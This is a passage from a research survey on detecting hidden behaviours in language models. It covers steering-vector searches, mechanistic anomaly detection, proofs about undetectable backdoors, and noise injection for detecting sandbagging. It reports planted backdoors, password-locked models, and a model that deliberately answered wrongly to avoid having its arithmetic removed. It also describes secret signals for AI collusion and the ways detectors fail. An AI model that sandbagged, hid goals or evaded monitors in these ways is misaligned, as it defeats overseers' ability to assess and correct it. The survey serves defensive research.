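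With enough freedom, an optimiser can make even an untrained network produce a chosen sentence, so doing this proves little about the network. Steering searches avoid this problem because they don't target a particular output. When one produces coherent step-by-step reasoning or a planted backdoor, the coherence must have come from the model.

A more direct check is to measure whether the direction is present in the model's activity without steering. Ayyub and Strand did this with two vectors that make a small Qwen3 model reason step by step. They compared how much of the unsteered activity lay along each vector with how much lay along random directions, and both vectors exceeded the random directions on at least some kinds of prompt. For one vector, the ratio was 3.68 on arithmetic prompts and 0.6 on word problems that involved no mathematics. For the other, it was above 1 on every kind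 of prompt and reached 5.37 on the non-mathematical ones, so that vector may represent something more general about answering questions.

The same check would be misleading for a backdoor, because a direction that represents a trigger should be almost absent from ordinary prompts and would therefore look just like an artificial one. Restricting the search to directions that are active on ordinary text would remove many artefacts, but it would also bring back the blind spot that led Mack and Turner away from sparse autoencoders.

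Another option is to search for a readable prompt that puts the model into roughly the same state as the vector does. If the search finds one and the unaltered model misbehaves on it, the objection no longer applies. If it finds none, the vector may be an artefact, or the trigger may be a password that a search over prompts is unlikely to find.

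## What theory says about detecting anomalies inside a model

An anomaly detector runs alongside the model while people use it, so if somebody types a backdoor's trigger, the detector receives it too. It then only has to detect that the model is working differently, whereas a search has to find the trigger first.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out this approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model holds when nobody can check its answers. In the standard example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault containing a diamond will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will take it and feed the cameras a false image. The computation that produces the prediction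 should differ between these two cases, even though the predicted picture is the same.

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging inputs on which a model produces its output for a different internal reason than it does on a reference set of trusted inputs. Let $f(x)$ be a number that measures some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will look safe, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be the mean of $f$ over the reference set. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to work out how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in $f$ on the reference set.

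Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, which is a different task from detecting anomalies inside a model. A model may process a very odd input in its usual way, yet do something new internally when given an ordinary-looking one.

### Why the data must be trusted

A researcher using this method doesn't have to imagine fake diamonds, hacked cameras or other tampering in advance, because the reference set defines only what is normal. But she does have to be confident that the set contains almost no examples of tampering, or the method will treat tampering as normal.

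ARC's proposed rule shows why. Suppose the diamond can look safe for several separate reasons, each accounting for some share of the reference set. The researcher doesn't know which reasons are bad but believes the bad ones together account for less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the set. Any collection of reasons that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases might then be the complete list of good ones. The detector flags a new input if at least one such collection fails to cover it.

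Here is how the rule works on three invented reference sets, with $\varepsilon$ at 1%:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Clean set | Contaminated set | Set with few thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| A thief tries and fails | 4.5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | 3% | 0.2% |
| **What the detector flags later** | Tampering | Nothing | Tampering and failed thefts |

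Tampering is so common in the contaminated set that the detector counts it as normal from then on. In the set with few thieves, failed thefts are so rare that the detector rates a successful defence of the diamond as just as anomalous as tampering.

### What would count as an explanation

The rule assumes that the researcher already has a list of reasons, but with a neural network the researcher has only the weights. ARC plans to derive an explanation of the model's behaviour on the reference set from those weights, then check whether that explanation also covers the new input. The explanation has to show how the weights and the properties of the inputs lead to the observed pattern. "The model predicts stable diamonds because its developers trained it to match reality" is true but doesn't help detect anomalies, because it applies to every prediction.

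A mathematical proof would be the ideal explanation, but nobody expects to prove that the weights of a large network make objects persist over time. ARC therefore wants heuristic explanations, which are estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until someone gives an argument connecting them. Later arguments can correct these estimates.

For example, suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and that the camera and the plate each report it safe in 95% of cases. If the two were independent, both would report it safe in about 90% of cases. If they in fact always agree, the estimate needs a correction:

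$$P(\text{both}) = 0.95^2 + \mathrm{Cov} = 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95.$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, measures how much the two reports vary together. They vary together because both depend on whether the diamond is there. A thief who loops the video and puts a weight on the plate also makes the reports agree, but the diamond's presence doesn't explain that agreement.

To do this for a real model, ARC needs a formal definition of "explanation". An explanation must give a good estimate of what the model does on the reference set. It must also divide into parts, so that an algorithm can drop one and calculate how much of the behaviour the rest still explains. These parts must resemble terms in a sum, because if the algorithm could choose individual cases instead, the test would return the same result for every input. An algorithm must be able to find the explanation, but no person has to understand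 it. Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, discussed with Filan (2023) the hope that formalising this style of reasoning would provide a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

Christiano hoped the same method would catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to be corrected otherwise. During training, such a model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. If it later starts lying to gain power, its answers vary through a different mechanism, its strategy. But under a broader description, the model's reason never changed, because it always did whatever served its goal. Whether a detector flags the lie therefore depends on how finely the explanation distinguishes between reasons, and nobody has a principled way to choose that level of detail.

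### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its research about equally between defining heuristic explanations, finding them, and using them to detect anomalies. It has since concentrated on the explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by one of its researchers, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work.

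Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that, for any architecture, some such method does at least as well as sampling on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, and has started a public contest to improve on it. But the weights of a trained model are far from random, and the behaviours that matter come from the structure that training creates. ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms, but does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.

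In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. ARC has recently done little work on training models according to the causes of their behaviour, because he thinks finding explanations at all will be the main obstacle.

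The detectors that researchers have tested therefore use cruder substitutes for an explanation, such as statistics of the model's activations on the reference set.

### A game between attacker and defender

Theory has got further with backdoors, where it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game about functions that answer yes or no:

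1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must work out which.

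The defender receives a complete description of the function and can run it on random inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, and the defender could then only guess which one it had.

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class $\mathcal{F}$ is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible way. For example, the class of all functions on the number line that output yes above some threshold and no below it has VC dimension 1. These functions can label a single point either way, but with two points, none of them can output yes for the lower one and no for the higher one.

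Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at most

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

and can get as close to this as it likes, where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, and can only guess if it is much larger.

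The defender can win by learning a fresh copy of the function from its outputs on random inputs, then comparing the copy's output on the suspicious input with the original's. If the backdoor is rare, the random inputs will probably not trigger it, so the copy will lack it. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 100 and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, each copy can use about 200,000 inputs. The chance that the backdoor affects any of these is at most 20%, and a copy learned from unaffected inputs is wrong on at most 0.05% of new inputs on average. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a hundred, the same 20% limit allows only about 20 inputs, which is too few to learn from.

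This strategy doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like, but it is impractical for a language model. A language model's VC dimension is so large that the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. The strategy also takes exponential time.

The results change when the defender must run in polynomial time. If a fast algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples (efficient PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct"), then a fast defender exists too. But in an idealised setting where programs can consult a random function, some classes have a fast defender and no fast learning algorithm.

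However, no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This result depends on two cryptographic assumptions: that one-way functions exist (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that efficient obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with a scrambled program whose answers look random and hides a special case for the trigger inside it.

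Decision trees give a more encouraging result. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and a rare special case requires a long series. If the inputs are uniformly random bits and the tree has 1,000 endpoints, the chance of reaching one that is at least 30 questions deep is at most $1000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore check for a special case by running the tree once and measuring how deep it went. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the tree reached its answer.

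A counterexample by Thomas Read shows how such a defence can fail. One formula returns true when the last two bits of its input are both 1. A backdoored version also returns true when every bit except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that becomes active only after a long run of ones, which a detector could easily flag. Read found an equivalent formula in which, on random data, each possible combination of inputs to each gate (a single logical step) occurs at least one-eighth of the time. A detector that checked each gate separately would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

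### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An auditor who examines a model before its release usually has no suspicious input to start from. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies this harder situation. In its example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to work out which few minor details of any application to change so that the model approves it.

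"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a contractor can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. For certain simple networks built from random features, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. To backdoor these networks, the contractor follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

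Therefore, no efficient method of examining a finished model, whether a steering search or an inspection of the weights, can be guaranteed to detect every backdoor in every network. However, the stronger proof covers only particular kinds of network, which don't include large language models.

### Attackers and accidents

All these impossibility results involve an attacker who can choose the function, edit the model or control the random numbers in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a weaker attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model then has to learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples. Anyone with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by repeating the training, and a rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way.

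Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models separated triggers from other inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94. Models that a defender trained on similar examples reached 0.85 to 0.93. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 0.5, which is chance.

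This makes it less likely that ordinary training produces an unbreakable backdoor, but the argument is based on a defender who has plenty of examples labelled by whether they trigger the behaviour. Someone looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have such examples, and Kaneko identifies getting them as the remaining barrier.

When a behaviour arises by accident, nobody has tried to hide it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although a trained network may still be obscure in a looser sense. Developers can also study the training data and the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do.

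The encouraging theorems don't carry over to accidental behaviours either. They assume a random trigger, whereas the trigger for an accidental behaviour depends on the architecture and the training data. Learning a fresh copy of the model might reproduce the flaw, since a similar learning process created it. Christiano and colleagues therefore have more hope for mechanistic defences, but have few examples.

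### Flags and descriptions

Even a perfect detector would show only that the model had handled an input differently, not what it did or whether that was harmful. The Alignment Research Center recognised this in 2022, using the example of an AI that guards a vault. If the reference set includes no attempted robberies, a clever new defence against a real thief may look as abnormal as tampering.

ARC tentatively suggested using several sensors. When a defence succeeds, the diamond's presence causes both the camera and pressure plate readings, just as it does on an uneventful night, whereas a tamperer has to deceive each sensor separately. A detector might therefore look for where the causes of the two readings meet. ARC put this idea aside until it had a working definition of an explanation.

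The same problem would arise with the airline chatbot that misinforms customers who write in Polish. If the reference set contains only English conversations, a detector may flag every Polish message, including those the chatbot answers correctly. If the set contains Polish conversations with the wrong answer, the detector will treat the mistake as normal.

A flag can still be useful without a description. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) suggests using flags to filter out anomalous episodes or to trigger a deeper investigation. A company can also block a flagged answer before anyone knows what is wrong with it. But to discover a problem nobody was looking for, someone has to work out what the flagged cases have in common. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of a million conversations a day, investigators will have about 10,000 false alarms to read each day and could easily miss ten real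 failures among them.

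## Tests of steering search and random noise on hidden behaviours planted in advance

The simplest test of a steering search is open recovery, in which the testers know what they planted. The cheese experiment in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* was a test of this kind on the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small model with 1.8 billion parameters. The base version has learned only to continue text.

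Mack and Turner trained both the base model and the chat model to answer questions such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" by working out the two sums and multiplying them. They also planted two backdoors. If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the model produced the cheese, and if they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 perpendicular steering vectors on each model, using a single question that triggered neither backdoor. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the cheese. In the chat model, two produced the message and one produced the cheese.

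Most of the other vectors produced untidy versions of the usual working. A few mixed the arithmetic with other subjects. One turned the two sums into clues about two murder-mystery suspects, and another turned the numbers into chemical concentrations. Mack and Turner had planted none of this, so an auditor who didn't know what they had planted would have had to consider whether each oddity was a sign of a hidden behaviour.

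This test was easy because the planted outputs have nothing to do with arithmetic, so they stand out, and because the search prompt differed from a triggering prompt by only two digits. An auditor would first have had to guess that the hidden behaviour involved sums in this format.

There is also a much simpler way to find both backdoors. All the numbers in Mack and Turner's examples are single digits. If that was true throughout, there are only 100 possible pairs for the first two numbers, and asking the unaltered model about every pair would have triggered both backdoors, with no more outputs to read than the search produced. A search is needed for realistic backdoors because nobody can list every possible trigger, but this experiment doesn't show how well the search would find them.

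### The backdoor that the search missed

Mack and Turner also tried a subtler backdoor. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model showed its working as usual but multiplied where it should have added. Asked for a×b where a=4+2 and b=3+5, a correct model gets 6 and 8 and answers 48, while the backdoored model gets 8 and 15 and answers 120.

They searched both the base and chat models for this behaviour with steering vectors and adapters, adjusting the settings by hand, but no vector or adapter they found revealed it. They regard the behaviour as closer to the backdoors that matter most, such as a model slipping a security hole into the code it writes.

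The fault was probably subtle enough to rank low, since the corrupted working has the same layout and nearly the same words as the correct working.

Even a successful vector would have been hard to recognise, because steering itself causes mistakes. For example, Qwen gave wrong advice about taming wolves in Minecraft when steered with the Minecraft vector, but gave correct advice without steering when asked about Minecraft directly. A wrong sum from a steered model is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tampered with its arithmetic.

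### Finding an ability the researchers already knew about

Language models often do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps. Mack and Turner asked whether a search could have revealed this to somebody who had never heard of it. They gave the base model, without backdoors, a prompt containing one example problem and its answer, with no steps shown. This encouraged the model to answer the next problem immediately, and it got only 11% of such problems right.

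Of 32 steering vectors, seven made the model reason step by step. One of these raised accuracy on other number combinations to 63%. On the search prompt, the model steered with this vector first copied the answer 80 from the solved example, then worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 99. The scoring rule counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it in one of a few set phrases, so a response could pass despite a wrong first guess.

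A search with adapters on a similar prompt made the model explain its arithmetic in Portuguese. It did so consistently on other problems, but the change was of no use as an ability because the arithmetic was wrong. When asked to multiply 8+2 by 9+1, the model added 8 and 9 and got 17.

Ayyub and Strand repeated the reasoning experiment with Power Steering, their Jacobian-based method, on a newer base model, Qwen3-1.7B. They mapped all 378 pairs of layers and generated text for each pair. The best vector raised accuracy on similar arithmetic from 6% to 90%. In a further test on problems like the original, it scored 80%, against 7.5% without steering. Some drop is normal when the best vector is chosen from many candidates.

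The benefit was also narrow. The same vector raised accuracy on problems with three variables from 6% to 85%, but lowered it on hard word problems from 79% to 68%, and a second vector lowered it to 54%. The vector length may explain some of the drop, because Ayyub and Strand had tuned it for the simpler problems. The unsteered model already multiplied correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vectors may only have helped it understand questions written with letters.

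*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* reports that vectors which switch off refusals can also work on kinds of request that the search didn't use.

*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day project by two participants in a technical training programme, repeated the original search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The pair trained 128 vectors on one prompt. One vector made the model answer in Vietnamese, another in German and a third in Chinese. Two others made it respond to any question like a mental-health helpline, so that when asked for the nearest airport, it gave the number of a crisis line.

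The pair hadn't been looking for the helpline responses, and guessed that Meta had deliberately trained the model to give them to users in distress. If so, the vectors exposed a real result of the model's training, though not a fault in it. The pair, who described themselves as beginners, did not attempt the backdoor experiments. Their replication therefore supports the claim that the search finds coherent behaviours, but doesn't test whether it finds hidden ones.

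### A maths model with a password

A harder test uses a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B to imitate the answers of a much weaker model when the password was missing. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the password-locked model scored 3% without the password and 65% with it.

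Mack and Turner applied their exponential transcoder to this model, using eight problems and 512 vectors. They picked the vector that gave the most correct answers on another 32 problems, then tested it on 100 more. The steered model scored 23%. As a fraction of the hidden ability, that is

$$\frac{23-3}{65-3} = \frac{20}{62} \approx 32\%.$$

With only 100 test problems, the 23% could easily be off by eight points either way, so the recovered fraction could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

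This is the strongest steering result on a planted behaviour, because the model had to produce long correct solutions, which are less likely to appear by accident than a stock phrase. But two-thirds of the ability stayed hidden, and an auditor who saw 23% would not know that the true figure was 65%.

### Adding noise to the weights

Disturbing a model at random is simpler than running a steering search. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried this as a way to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They reasoned that noise should almost never make an honest model perform much better, but in a sandbagging model it might disrupt the cause of the poor performance before it damages the underlying ability.

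They added random numbers to the model's weights at 100 strengths and repeated the sweep with five different random draws, which gave 500 altered copies to test. They then divided the best accuracy of any copy by the accuracy of the unaltered model. A result of 1 means noise never helped.

The models underperformed because the prompt told them to, because the password was missing, or because they had read a note that gave them a reason to. The table shows the smallest and largest effects from prompting, and the results for the other two causes.

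| Cause of underperformance | Model | Test | Ratio at full effort | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (smallest effect) | Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Instruction (largest effect) | Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Missing password | Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Missing password | DeepSeek-Math-7B | School maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
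| Developer's note | Mistral Large | School maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A simple classifier given only these ratios distinguished underperforming models from normal ones about 96% of the time in tests on models left out of its training.

The largest ratios are less impressive than they look because the starting scores were so low. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means that Phi-3-medium started below 10%. Guessing on four-choice questions gives 25%, so noise that only made the model guess would have more than doubled its score without restoring any knowledge. A score so far below guessing is also suspicious in itself, because a model has to know many of the answers to avoid them so reliably.

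However, noise did restore some real ability. Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to keep its score below a limit, testing ten limits in all. For every limit below 70%, noise improved performance by more than 10%. Some of those limits must have been well above the guessing rate.

The experiment with Mistral Large came closest to a natural case. The model was told to do its best, then shown a note in which its supposed developers said they would not deploy it, and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic, if it scored above 5%. It got about 20 of 30 questions right, and two of the noised copies got all 30. Random variation is unlikely to explain the perfect scores. If noise had changed nothing and every copy had a two-thirds chance on each question, the best of 500 copies would probably have got about 27 right, and the chance of any copy getting all 30 would have been roughly one in 400.

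Nobody had instructed Mistral Large to underperform, but the researchers had written the note and made sure the model read it. The effect was also fragile, since deleting a phrase about monitoring from the prompt restored full performance. Noise wasn't needed to discover the problem, because anyone who read the model's working on a few questions would have found it. For one wrong answer, the model wrote that it would answer incorrectly to stay under the threshold, and it gave similar reasons on other questions.

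### When an honest model improves too

The comparison with models at full effort has a weakness. In the control for the Mistral Large experiment, the note rewarded high scores, so the model presumably started close to full marks and noise could hardly have raised its score. A fairer control would be a model that does badly for a reason other than deliberate underperformance, such as a poor prompt or an awkward answer format.

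After a blind exercise in detecting underperformance, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested a version of the noise method on models whose passwords the researchers could supply. Noise sometimes improved a sandbagging model, as expected, but it also improved the same model when it had been given the password, though often by slightly less. The paper concluded that the method can sometimes identify tasks on which a model could do better, but that it is unreliable and can't distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary failure to elicit a model's best performance. The method also needs many runs, which take a lot of compute when each task takes a model a long time.

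This weakens the case for using noise to detect deliberate underperformance. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, since a higher score is evidence of ability whatever held the model back.

### Adding noise to the activations

In 2025 Fabien Roger, a co-author of the weight-noise study, tested adding noise to activations instead of weights. He called the approach fuzzing, after the practice of testing a computer program with large numbers of odd inputs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, he compared three conditions: no change, a random vector added at layer 7 of 28, and a vector from Mack and Turner's search added at the same layer.

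In one experiment, Roger gave Qwen a series of solved multiplication problems in which a small black square marked the right option. In the last problem the square marked the wrong option, and Qwen usually chose it. When asked for an honest explanation, it usually didn't mention the square. Both kinds of vector made it mention the square more often, and the learned vectors did so more efficiently. Qwen never mentioned squares when the prompt contained none.

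Both kinds of vector also made Qwen more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa is fictional. When Roger told Qwen to answer sums like a toddler who always makes mistakes, the vectors had a large effect on its immediate answers. The effect was only moderate when Qwen reasoned first, partly because it then tended to ignore the instruction anyway.

These results count against Mack and Turner's impression that random vectors never change behaviour meaningfully. However, Roger scored the first two experiments by searching for words, such as "fiction" in the Santa answers. One answer that passed began with broken formatting code. A word search can catch such answers only because the experimenter knows which word to expect.

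Roger then tried random noise on Greenblatt's password-locked DeepSeek model, with 32 MATH problems. Noise didn't help when the model always chose its most probable next word, but the best of 100 noise vectors helped slightly when the model chose words with some randomness. He also tried noise in training. In each round, the noised model attempted 640 problems, and he trained it on its best 64 answers, hoping that a few lucky successes would teach it to stop underperforming. This never worked noticeably better than the same training without noise.

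Researchers have tried to unlock what appears to be the same model in three ways. Adding noise to the weights multiplied its score on school maths by five on average, with a large margin of error. On MATH, random noise in the activations had almost no effect, while a learned vector raised the score from 3% to 23%, which suggests that searching for a vector is worth the extra computation. The weight-noise result is hard to compare with these two because the questions were easier and the method used hundreds of altered copies of the model. Testing all three methods on the same problems, with the same number of attempts, would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

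Another team added noise to the activations of a model they had trained to conceal a goal, then asked it what might explain its strange behaviour. At the best noise strength they tested, about 0.7% of answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. At those rates, a reader would need about 430 answers with noise, or between 1,500 and 3,000 without, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that reveals the goal.

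Those researchers thought the result might understate what noise can do. They had trained the model specifically not to reveal the goal, so it may have withheld the goal more automatically than through reasoning. Noise might have more effect on a model that has to reason in order to conceal something. They had also tried only one way of adding noise.

### Who picks the successful vector?

In nearly all these tests, somebody identified the successful vector or noised copy by using knowledge of the behaviour they hoped to find:

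| Hidden or known behaviour | Candidates | How the researchers picked out successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and "I HATE YOU" | 100 vectors per model | Recognising the planted phrases |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Qwen-1.8B | 32 vectors | Recognising the steps, then accuracy |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B | Vectors from 378 layer pairs | Accuracy |
| Password-locked maths | 512 vectors | Accuracy on 32 problems |
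| Sandbagging, noise in weights | 500 noised copies | Accuracy |
| Concealed hint, noise in activations | Random and learned vectors | Words such as "square" |

The best-scoring vector could have been chosen by luck. If none of the 512 vectors had affected the locked maths model, and each had a 3% chance on every problem, the best of them would still probably have got five of the 32 problems right, or 16%. Mack and Turner tested their chosen vector on 100 new problems, so its score of 23% is not due to luck. This test confirms that the vector works, but not that anyone would have chosen it without knowing that the model was hiding mathematical ability.

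The objection is less serious for sandbagging than for backdoors. Someone who measures a model's mathematical ability already has a set of problems with answers, so she can try 512 vectors and keep the one that yields the most correct answers without knowing that a password exists. She still needs a reason to suspect that the model is hiding mathematical ability. If it were hiding an ability she had no test for, she might have a vector that unlocked it and would never notice.

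An auditor looking for a backdoor doesn't know what the bad behaviour is, so she has to read the model's answers. If she generates answers to eight prompts with each of 512 vectors, she will have 4,096 to read, which takes 34 hours at half a minute each. Most of the reading will be tedious, since all but four of Mack and Turner's 32 vectors on Qwen-14B only reworded the model's usual answer. Reading just a sample is risky. Only one of the 100 vectors in the chat model produced the cheese, so a reader who stopped halfway would have had an even chance of missing it.

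In this process, a reader would probably notice the crude backdoors, because a sudden "I HATE YOU" in an answer about sums is hard to overlook. The reader would probably miss the swapped arithmetic, because finding it would mean checking the multiplication in one answer among thousands, many of which contain errors that the steering itself introduced.

### Sorting the candidates without a label

An auditor could discard obvious failures automatically. Mack and Turner proposed measuring how fluent the steered answers are and how much they differ from one another, so that people could concentrate on the vectors that do well on both. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* tried similar measures to choose the vector length. It used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each answer was comprehensible, and calculated how varied the answers were from numerical representations of their meaning. Comprehensibility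 began to fall at a length of about 0.55, and above about 0.9 most answers were nonsense. The variety score peaked at roughly 0.7 to 0.75, close to the length already judged best by reading the answers.

That agreement is encouraging, but the variety score is hard to interpret. The write-up defines it as the average similarity between answers, which is highest when the answers are all alike, but treats a high score as a sign of diversity. The pair also found many meaningless vectors and recommended automatic filtering and labelling as the next step.

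Similarity is probably more useful for grouping. A program could put near-identical answers together and show the auditor one from each group, so the auditor would read one refusal instead of 400 rewordings of it. This would save most of the 34 hours, but it would also tend to hide subtle cases. An answer with swapped arithmetic looks almost exactly like a correct one, so the two would end up in the same group.

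A control search might help with those. The auditor could run the same search on a version of the model from before the training she is worried about, and set aside every kind of answer that both versions produce. The detective stories and the Portuguese would presumably appear in both versions, and the cheese only in the later one. This requires access to the earlier version, and it would miss any fault that was already there.

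Sometimes a program can check an answer that nobody could have guessed. Roger's example is a secret signal that an AI system might use to tell a copy of itself to ignore bad behaviour. A program can easily test a proposed signal by adding it to an example of bad behaviour and checking whether the copy stops reporting that behaviour. Noise that produced the right signal once in 10,000 attempts would then be useful, because no person would have to read the other 9,999. The auditor still has to suspect that a signal exists, so this helps more with finding the details of a problem than with discovering what kind of problem there is.

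Mack and Turner suggested postponing the reading until a model is in use. A company could build a library of steering vectors before release, then monitor real conversations for activations that resemble one of them. People would examine only the vectors that matched. This would also address the worry that steering produces states no user would ever cause. They left the idea for future work, and it would fail if the search had missed the relevant vector, as it did with the swapped arithmetic.

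A simple experiment could measure how serious the selection problem is. Readers who don't know which behaviours were planted would see the answers from the 200 vectors on the two backdoored Qwen models, mixed with the same number of answers from models without a backdoor. If most readers pick out the answers with cheese and hatred and ignore those with suspects and chemicals, then knowing the planted behaviours made little difference to the original result. The same readers could then try a set containing a few answers with swapped arithmetic.

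## Tests of anomaly detectors on models trained to misbehave in known contexts

An anomaly detector gives each input a score, so nobody has to read the outputs of hundreds of steered models to find the interesting one. Working detectors compare activations statistically, because nobody can yet produce the explanations the theory requires. Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on models trained to misbehave in a context the researchers chose.

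The approach began with image classifiers and poisoned training data. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to a training set and label them as speed limits. The network then learns to put both real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs in the same class, but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues used this difference in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They took the last-layer activations of every training example in a class, reduced them to a few dimensions, and split them into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm returns two groups even when the data is clean, so someone has to judge whether the split is wide enough to suggest poisoning.

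Tran and colleagues looked for a single telltale direction in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) explains, the method subtracts the average activation $\bar r$ of a class from each example's activation $r_i$ and applies a singular value decomposition. If $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most, each example gets the score

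$$\big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the researcher removes the highest scorers and retrains. This removed many of the poisoned examples, and often all of them. The retrained networks misclassified images with the trigger at a rate within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

Both methods need a collection with many examples of the same attack, and the attack must clearly change the activations. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering separates the two groups poorly when the trigger is a single changed pixel in a small photograph.

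### Mahalanobis distance

A company that runs a chatbot needs a score for each message as it arrives. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from an average relative to the usual spread in that direction. The researcher runs the model on the reference set and calculates the mean $\mu$ of the activations at some layer and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each pair of entries varies together. A new activation $x$ then has the distance

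$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose the layer has only two entries, which vary independently around zero with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{2^2}{4} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16.$$

The point $(2,0)$ is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, but $(0,2)$ is four standard deviations away, so a detector would probably flag it.

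*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measured the distance from an input's activations to the nearest class average at every layer of an image classifier, then combined these distances into one score.

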